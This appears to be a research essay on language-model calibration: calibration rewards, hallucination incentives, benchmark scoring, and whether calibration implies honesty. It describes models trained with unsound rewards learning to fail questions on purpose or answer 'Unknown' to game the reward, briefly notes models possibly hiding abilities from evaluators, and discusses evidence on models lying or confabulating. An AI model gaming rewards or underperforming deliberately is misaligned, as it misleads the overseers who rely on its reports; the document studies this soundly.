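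Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before answering, breaks calibration for a different reason. A model usually cannot predict the answer to a hard problem before working through it, so the condition in the theory does not hold. Base models that reasoned about mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 attempts at each problem. The same models were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

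The two techniques that did most to turn language models into useful products also damage a form of calibration that base models have without special effort. Much of the calibration research since then has tried to repair that damage.

Repeated sampling does not change the model. But once a developer has 50 answers to a question, the obvious step is to return the most common one, which is often more accurate than a single attempt. The method that measures confidence then also improves the product, but it requires running the model many times per question.

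### Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

Companies train reasoning models largely with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward a wild guess costs nothing, and stated confidence has no effect at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to:

y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model loses a penalty equal to its Brier score on that answer. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is:

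p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [−q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so even with the calibration penalty, the model gets more reward for choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

However, the calibration reward gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The ordinary reward adds 0.10 in both cases. This weaker incentive is one possible cause of the accuracy losses described below.

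Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to answer questions about sets of short texts, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the new reward raised it to 62.1%. Calibration error was 53 points before training, 37 after ordinary training and 3 with the new reward.

The drop in calibration error from 53 to 37 under ordinary training is almost certainly the accuracy effect from the previous section rather than better calibration. This model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 points, so it apparently gave nearly every answer with full confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing, compared with 0.69 for the model trained with the calibration reward.

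Nearly all of the new method's large capability gain over the untrained model comes from reinforcement learning, which companies would do anyway, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on correctness alone. Two studies from September 2026 allow more such comparisons. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues) both retrained an 8-billion-parameter model with the same calibration reward.

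| Study | Training | Test | Accuracy: ordinary → calibration reward | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Questions on texts | Same kind | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 |
| Damani and colleagues | Questions on texts | Six other tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Five other tests | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 |
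| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 20 → 16 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Code | 49.5% → 50.2% | 32 → 23 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 18 → 8 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Mathematics | 56.4% → 51.5% | 34 → 17 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 32 → 14 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | General reasoning | 43.9% → 44.0% | 52 → 31 |

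Calibration error fell in all ten comparisons. Accuracy fell in six and rose in four, with an average loss of just under one point. The calibration reward therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, if it changes accuracy at all, which should reassure anyone worried that calibration research also makes models more capable. However, the models were small by 2026 standards and all came from the Qwen family. Calibration also remained poor on unfamiliar tasks, with errors of 17 to 31 points.

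A developer can leave the answers unchanged and train a separate model to predict which ones are right. Damani and colleagues also tried this. On mathematics, the separate model had the same calibration error as the model trained with the calibration reward (10 points) and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar tasks, it did worse on both measures. This method also requires running two large models instead of one.

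### Rewards that teach a model to fail

The correctness part of the reward is essential. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a calibrated model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models actually learn to do this. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards based only on confidence, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

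Less extreme versions of the problem are harder to spot. If a developer keeps the reward for correctness but doubles the calibration penalty, a calibrated model's expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p, its chance of answering correctly, is below 50%. The model then gets a higher expected reward by failing those questions on purpose. On questions about texts, this reward cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. It cut accuracy to almost nothing on one set of mathematics problems but made hardly any difference on another. Some models trained with unsound rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

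Tan and colleagues proved which rewards are safe from this problem, including the one used by Damani and colleagues. In most of the experiments, the safe rewards gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training. But the proof is not a guarantee in practice, because one safe reward still cut accuracy on the easier problems in a mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%.

That reward penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, whereas the original penalty, (q − p)², treats them alike. Safety researchers might well prefer the unequal version, because overconfidence usually harms a person relying on a model more than underconfidence does. Among the rewards tested, those designed to discourage overconfidence tended to produce less of it.

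### Models that repeat a few confidence values

Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the answers had confidence below 50%. The calibration reward did not fix this. A trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it produces, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence gets almost no signal that 30% would have earned a higher reward. Wang and colleagues proved that the training pressure to change how often a model states a given confidence value shrinks in proportion to how often the model already states it. In the training run they tracked, calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve. That run does not represent the general picture, since average AUROC in their final mathematics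 tests was 0.82 with the calibration reward and 0.72 for the untrained model.

To fix this, the researchers add a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers give each answer a confidence, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then train the model on equal numbers of answers at each confidence level, so that it gets used to stating all of them. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

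Adding this step to the calibration reward cut calibration error on mathematics from 14 to 9 points and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy also rose, by an average of 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on other tasks across five reinforcement-learning methods. The source of the accuracy gain is unclear because the extra step includes practice on correct solutions, and the main comparison doesn't include a model given the same practice followed by ordinary training on correctness.

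Fan and colleagues used confidence as a training signal. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary and uses their relative probability as the confidence, instead of having the model write out a number. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. Because it is part of the model's internal calculation, training can adjust it directly without waiting for the model to produce a better number by chance.

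CREDO then gives more weight to confident answers that turn out wrong and doubtful ones that turn out right. In one training run, accuracy on mathematics was 75.3% with this weighting and 72.1% without it. Having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty also helped, as accuracy was 70.9% without that step. The method is designed to make the model more capable by improving its calibration.

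CREDO also produced the most useful confidence scores. Among the half of the mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary calibration reward and 92.7% for training on correctness alone. A safety team deciding which answers to check would prefer CREDO, but it would also get a stronger model.

Some recent work aims for higher accuracy, but *RL-ARC* (2026) aims only to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. It trains on confidence stated during the reasoning as well as after it.

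### Predicting whether a model can solve a problem

The methods so far mostly concern whether a particular answer is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how likely a model is to solve a given problem, before it has produced an answer. It calls a model's confidence "capability calibrated" if it matches the share of right answers the model would give over many attempts. The researchers estimated this share from 100 attempts.

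The difference matters because a model may solve the same problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds 70% of the time, a confidence of 70% is perfect when judged against that success rate. The same confidence has an average Brier score of 0.21 when judged against single answers, because each answer is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues proved that the two scores differ by the variance of the model's success from one attempt to the next.

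One use they demonstrated is predicting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability μ of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The researchers estimated μ with a probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity as it reads the question. Running the probe takes less computation than generating a single word. At 64 attempts on a mathematics test, the probe's average squared error was between 0.003 and 0.015 for the three models. A comparison method based on whether one sampled answer was right had errors of 0.04 to 0.15, but it is easy to beat because one attempt is weak evidence of the chance of success over 64.

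They also demonstrated a way to divide a fixed amount of computing among problems. If each attempt at a problem has a chance μ of succeeding, attempt k + 1 adds μ(1 − μ)^k to the overall chance of solving it. A second attempt adds 9 percentage points if μ is 90%, 21 points if it is 30%, and about 1 point if it is 1%. Giving each attempt to the problem where it added most solved more problems than dividing attempts equally. The model itself did not change, but the system built around it became more capable with the same amount of computing, provided that something could recognise a right answer.

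Yang and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the work contributes to safer deployment because systems could abstain or ask for human oversight when a model is likely to fail. That is plausible, but their two main demonstrations test neither abstention nor requests for oversight. They show better performance forecasts and cheaper problem-solving, which are product benefits.

Checking models for dangerous abilities may be a more promising safety use, though they did not test it. People who do this work also need to know what happens over many attempts, since a model that completes a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Capability-calibrated confidence could give an early estimate of such risks with little compute, if it proved reliable for rare successes and if the model did not hide its abilities.

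### Where calibration still leaves capabilities unchanged

| Method | Change in accuracy | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None, if the model gives its top answer | Correcting classifiers' probabilities; included in the popular software library scikit-learn |
| Repeated sampling | None in the model; returning the most common answer often helps | Flagging doubtful answers, at a high running cost |
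| Separate model that predicts errors | None | Flagging doubtful answers |
| Calibration reward | −4.9 to +2.3 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning | Declining doubtful questions; weighting votes between several answers |
| Extra training on varied confidence values | +1.2 points on mathematics and +1.5 elsewhere, on average | Declining questions or passing them to another model |
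| CREDO | +3.2 points on mathematics from giving surprises more weight | Fine control over which questions to decline |
| Capability calibration | None in the model; more problems solved for the same computing | Allocating computing and forecasting performance |

The 2022 claim that calibration research leaves capabilities unchanged is still exactly true of temperature scaling and of separate models that predict errors, as long as developers use the results only to report confidence. It is approximately true of the calibration reward, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. It is false for CREDO, which uses confidence to make the model learn better.

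Confidence estimates can also make a system more accurate without changing its model. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence in it. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote. Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones is useful for oversight, and it can also improve performance by helping to select better answers.

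A project that retrains a model to improve calibration should compare the result with a model that had the same data and compute but no calibration training. The project should also report how much accuracy a developer could gain by using the new confidence scores to choose between answers.

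## How much of the work industry and academia would do anyway

Funding a calibration method that doesn't change a model's abilities can still be a poor use of safety money if a company or university would soon have developed the method anyway. Suppose a grant lets a team cut a model's calibration error from 15 points to 5 this year, and the model's developer would have done the same 18 months later. The grant would provide at most 18 months of better calibration, and less if the developer replaces the model sooner.

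The 2022 ratings gave calibration the lowest mark for neglectedness, based partly on a guess about how many people worked on it. Research activity since then supports that mark. In 2026 at least four teams published work on training models to state accurate confidence: Tan and colleagues, the *RL-ARC* team, and, within a single month, Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Companies do this kind of research too. Anthropic ran the largest of the early studies, and Apple's researchers worked out why base models are calibrated at all. In April 2026 *Nature* published a paper, written mostly by OpenAI employees, on why models guess when they should admit ignorance.

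The OpenAI paper matters most for judging how much of this work would happen anyway. It is evidence that a leading company already funds calibration research, but it argues that the way the industry scores its models has been pushing them away from good calibration.

### Why next-word training produces confident errors

The first version of the argument appeared in September 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and ask why a model would produce one even if its training text contained no mistakes.

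"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a model's training data, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or never. A name doesn't predict a birthday, so the model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. Yet text that begins "she was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so a model trained to imitate text will supply one. If it never saw the right date, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

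How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, then about a fifth of the birthdays the model has to supply later will be ones it never saw, and it will get nearly all of those wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. With at least 99% probability:

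error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms total about 2 percentage points, so the model errs at least 18% of the time, minus δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the total probability that its training text gives to those statements. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero for the same reason that it tends to calibrate base models.

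The proof relies on the idea that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Anyone with access to a model can use it as a crude truth detector by accepting every statement that it gives more than a certain probability. If no detector can tell a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates, a model that imitates its training text will inevitably write some wrong ones. The model's error rate is at least about twice the detector's.

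A model that answers "I don't know" to everything can avoid hallucinating despite the bound, because its output differs so much from the training text that δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This doesn't count against calibration research, because by calibration they mean the match between a model's output and its training text. A model can depart from the text by declining to name a date and still put a correct 1-in-365 probability on any particular guess, so calibrated confidence does not force it to hallucinate.

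Rare facts are only one cause of language models' errors. Models often invent book and article references, even though published works tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less well than databases do. Early chatbots also miscounted letters because they processed text in chunks longer than a letter.

### Why the errors survive later training

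Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does so only partly, because developers choose between models by accuracy, and on most tests a declined question scores the same as a wrong answer. On those tests, guessing instead of declining can only raise a model's score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of the preprint, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate across all the questions, but the newer model was right on nearly half of those it answered, compared with about a quarter for the older one.

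In a later rerun, the newer model also chose well which questions to decline, an ability called discrimination that an accuracy score doesn't show. Kalai and colleagues found that it was right on 16.0% of the questions, wrong on 20.8% and declined the rest. When they told it to make its best guess, it answered almost everything and was right on 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini. It was therefore right on about 43% of its original answers, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it gave when told to guess.

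The researchers examined ten benchmarks featured on four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included SWE-bench, which tests models on real programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which reports calibration error but ranks models by accuracy. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

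### The proposed penalty

The remedy is an old one from school exams: take points off for wrong answers. In the version that Kalai and colleagues propose, the test's instructions state a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

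Answering beats declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. The model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint misprints it as 2.)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
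|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Hallucination research already commonly penalized errors. The new parts are telling the model the penalty, which the researchers call an open rubric, and applying it to the tests that companies already compete on. When the penalty isn't stated, a model that often declines to answer scores best under high penalties, and one that rarely declines scores best under low ones. Stating the penalty lets a single model score best under all of them. Testers can also check the model's confidence without asking it for a number, by raising the confidence threshold for answering and seeing which answers it withdraws.

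The researchers tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a fix for hallucination. With this fix, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They tried the fix in February 2026 on four leading models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each cell below gives the score without the fix, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
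|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On ordinary accuracy, the fix lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, so a company that was the only one to adopt it would have dropped in the rankings. With a penalty of 1, the fix raised every model's score, whether or not the researchers stated the rule. The gains in the "told to guess" column are weaker evidence, because declining to answer is pointless there and the researchers used a different fix that picks the better of the two answers. The experiment shows that the penalty removes the disincentive to adopt the fix, while stating the penalty mainly makes the comparison between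 models fair.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could follow stated confidence thresholds perfectly and still misjudge how serious an error would be for an ordinary user.

### Safety research or product research

This work counts as safety work by its place in OpenAI's organisation. Kalai, the lead author, works on safe and ethical AI there under Alex Beutel, who describes his job as leading the company's safety research, including safety training, oversight and interpretability.

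The work's stated purpose is mostly reliability. OpenAI introduced the preprint as part of making its systems "more useful and reliable", and the *Nature* paper ends with the hope that better scoring can make reliability improvements worthwhile. Neither version cites deception or loss of human control as a reason for the work. A funder can therefore infer little from the team's name about which problem the work solves. But OpenAI, which has a large commercial stake in fewer wrong answers, already assigns safety staff to the problem, so an outside grant for the same research would mostly pay for work the company already funds.

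### What the market rewards

Competition has already brought the idea into commercial leaderboards. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs one of the most detailed leaderboards. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 economically important topics, such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%.

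The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the benchmark, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. The blog Live in the Future gave its hallucination rate as 86% and calculated that it produced 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrong, which is 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

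The top models on the benchmark have changed quickly. At its launch in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late April 2026, a newer Grok model had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. On 1 November 2026, the lowest rates on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions, were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

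The published figures are enough to estimate roughly how three of these models would score under stiffer penalties if they behaved as they did on the benchmark.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score (penalty 1) | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April, older questions) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | −54 | −276 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November) | 68% | 22% | about 70% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
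| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 | 18 |

A user who can easily check answers would choose Claude Fable 5.1, which gives the most correct ones. Gemini 4 Carbon would be far better for a user if an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

This spread supports both sides of the argument over whether companies would do this work anyway. By the blog's figures, the hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the spring to 11% or less in the autumn. The revised questions may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it. Nobody outside Google had to fund the improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon also remained a leading model, ranking third overall in mid-November behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

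A company can still lead the overall rankings without a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led its overall ranking but "trails the frontier on hallucination". The model scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates in 2025, but a year later its flagship had a rate of about 70%. Funders therefore cannot count on steady improvement by default, because each company decides with each release how much caution to trade for knowledge, and some decide against caution.

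A low hallucination rate is also weaker evidence of calibration than it appears, because a model can get a very low rate by declining whenever it has the slightest doubt, including on questions it would have got right. In September 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4%, together with its absence from the top three net scores, implies that it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly. To find out whether a model declined questions it would have got right, testers would have to make it answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

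Still, benchmark scoring has moved in the direction researchers wanted, toward penalizing wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its main ranking and avoiding hallucination 5%. Even with the smaller weight on hallucination, an extra guess by a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results raises its overall score only if the guess has at least about a 58% chance of being right. This assumes that the hallucination component is 100% minus the hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis, its separate index for models that make routine decisions includes a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. In 2025, that exam was among nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining.

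### The case for leaving calibration to the market

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, help us judge which safety work companies will do unprompted. They sorted 80 papers by safety approach, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Because companies may keep some research private, they also considered the companies' incentives to pursue each approach, including reputation, regulation and whether the work would make products more useful. They singled out three areas with few or no papers and weak incentives: multi-agent safety, designing systems to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give harmful tendencies in order to study them.

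The count is out of date, but it is still useful to ask whether companies have a commercial incentive to do the work, and for calibration they have a strong one. A lawyer or programmer who has to redo work because of a confident error will notice and may switch supplier. Public rankings show the difference between suppliers to buyers who haven't yet had this problem. Most of the methods are published and fairly cheap to apply. A funder with a fixed budget who follows this reasoning would leave calibration to the companies and fund work on model organisms, because few customers will ask for those.

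The argument that industry would do this work anyway is strong for calibration in general but weaker for some kinds of calibration, because companies have a commercial incentive to fix only the failures that customers or testers can see. That incentive is much stronger for an assistant that invents a court case than for one that is slightly too sure of a conclusion nobody will ever check.

### What commercial demand leaves undone

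The clearest gap is in questions whose answers nobody knows. Calibration rewards, the penalty rule and every leaderboard described here work only when someone can check whether each answer was right. Jackson and colleagues, for example, took their questions from authoritative sources, so the answers were already known. If a model is 95% confident in a new scientific explanation that has only a 60% chance of being right, the customer cannot tell and so does not complain to the developer. Calibration learned on checkable questions may not carry over to these cases. So far, models trained with the calibration reward have remained poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. The market does not directly pay for projects that measure or improve this carry-over, for example by using forecasts that come due later or questions that only specialists can grade.

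The 2022 raters made an exception for calibration against adversaries, which still looks reasonable. Commercial tests do guard against one form of cheating by developers. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, so there is little sign that developers have tuned their models to the public ones. A test of calibration against adversaries would instead include attempts to make the model sure of something false, whether through a person, a document or another AI system. Companies have reasons to resist manipulation in general, but a corrupted confidence score hurts a customer only if the customer uses such scores to decide what to check. A ranking of factual recall also wouldn't detect the corruption.

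Commercial testing is poorly suited to rare, high-stakes cases because confirming a low error rate takes many answers. If a model makes no errors in n answers, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. The original AA-Omniscience has about 143 questions per topic, so a perfect score on one topic would still leave room for an error rate of about 2%. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, testers would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake. People who run a leaderboard comparing dozens of models every month have little reason to collect that many answers in one narrow field.

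The leading models also did worst at demanding thresholds. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that a wrong answer would lose them 3 or 9 points, all four finished below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. They became more cautious as the penalty rose, but not nearly cautious enough. Those models are now out of date, and Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that at least one successor would do better. But companies compete on a net score with a threshold of 50%, and a model can do well on it while remaining badly overconfident at 90%.

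Shared scoring standards are the remaining gap, and the one closing fastest. A scoring rule benefits everyone who compares models, whoever pays for it, so no single company has much reason to maintain one. A company that makes its model more cautious before the scoring rules change loses accuracy points for no benefit. Each company can also choose a score that makes its own models look good. Anthropic already reports a net score in its documentation, and OpenAI's newer small model beats its older one under the rule OpenAI proposed. A neutral body could set several thresholds, tell the models what they are, and publish accuracy with and without the option to decline. This would cost little, since the experiment on four models cost $2,779 and the code is public. Artificial Analysis has already supplied a single-threshold version for commercial reasons, so a safety funder would now contribute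 only the stricter thresholds and the work of persuading those who run the remaining accuracy-only benchmarks to adopt them.

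## Whether calibrated confidence makes a model more honest

A funder who accepts that companies will reduce overconfidence on their own might still pay for calibration research if it made models more honest. Honesty depends on how well a model's statements match its internal state, which may be mistaken. Some researchers, however, treat calibration and honesty as the same thing. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for example, evaluates honesty by whether a model's confidence matches its ability, typically measured by whether its answers are correct.

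### Overconfidence as a misreport

The argument that calibration serves honesty assumes that a model has an internal estimate of its chance of being right. The model's answers also convey a level of confidence, either as a number or through their wording, since a flat statement suggests near-certainty. If the internal estimate is 60% and the answer conveys 95%, the model has misreported its own state. Training that makes the two match removes the misreport. This is a small part of honesty, but researchers can check it because they can try to measure both numbers. They have no comparable way to check what a model says about its goals.

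Let p be the share of answers that are right, r the model's internal estimate of that share, and q the confidence it states. Then:

q − p = (q − r) + (r − p)

Calibration research measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. This gap has two parts. The difference between the stated confidence and the model's internal estimate is the misreport, which is a matter of honesty. The difference between the internal estimate and the accuracy is the error in the model's self-knowledge. If a model is right 60% of the time, has an internal estimate of 70% and states 95%, the gap is 35 percentage points, of which 25 are misreport and 10 are error in self-knowledge.

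| Model | Right (p) | Internal estimate (r) | Stated (q) | Calibration gap (q − p) | Misreport (q − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% | 95% | 35 points | 25 points |
| Perfectly calibrated | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0 | −10 points |
| Perfectly honest | 60% | 70% | 70% | 10 points | 0 |

The calibration rewards described earlier compare stated confidence with outcomes, so they push q towards p and could produce the model in the second row. That model is better calibrated than the honest one, but it states less confidence than it has. The reward still removes most of the misreport in this example, and it might remove all of it if training also improved the internal estimate. A calibration score can't distinguish between these two cases.

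Lin and colleagues thought that a model that stayed calibrated across diverse questions would probably be reporting its own beliefs. That is plausible when the model's stated confidence also separates its right answers from its wrong ones, since doing so requires some internal signal of what the model knows.

### Evidence of an internal estimate

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers a question or says "I don't know". When someone asks about a person, the model declines by default. Internal signals that respond to familiar names suppress this default, and the model answers. Some hallucinations seem to happen when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the requested fact.

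This is good evidence that an internal signal controls when the model expresses ignorance. But the signal tracks familiarity, which is only a rough guide to knowledge. When the signal is wrong, the error is mostly in the model's self-knowledge, and the confident answer may closely match its mistaken internal state. Making such a model more honest would therefore not stop the hallucination.

Other studies have found that models contain internal information that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that a model's internal activity encodes calibration information and stated confidence along perpendicular directions, so a change along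 one doesn't affect the other. It also cites research identifying circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. The paper concludes that the models have a usable signal but don't express it in the confidence they state.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their internal confidence in 30 models from three families, on eight classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. Across individual questions, the two were only weakly related, though more strongly on easier questions. Instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence than base models, and the gap between their stated and internal confidence was larger. Prompts that cued a confident attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence.

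Part of the gap between a model's internal and stated confidence can come from the way researchers measure internal confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. Suppose a model writes "The capital is Paris" and is certain of the first three words but only 50% sure of "Paris". The average is 87.5%, compared with 50% if it had answered only "Paris". Stated confidence can also be hard to measure. With the best of three prompts, one of the two models in that study gave a readable confidence number on only one of five trial questions, and the missing numbers are not evidence of either honesty or dishonesty.

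A probe of the model's internal activity avoids the wording problem, but it may pick up information that the model never uses, because researchers usually fit it to examples already labelled true or false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined cases where a probe and the model's own output disagreed about whether a statement was true, which some researchers had taken as evidence that models lie. They sorted the disagreements into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity, where each method does better on different inputs. In many cases the probe did better because it was better calibrated on uncertain answers. The models are old, but such a disagreement is still not enough to show that a model is lying.

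### Whether a hallucination is a knowing guess

The best-known case that models are aware of their hallucinations is *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Like Kalai and colleagues, Alexander attributes hallucinations to incentives to guess, and he adds that next-word training rewards even a one-in-a-million guess when it is correct. As evidence that the model is aware it is guessing, he says that researchers observing a model during a hallucination see features related to deception become active.

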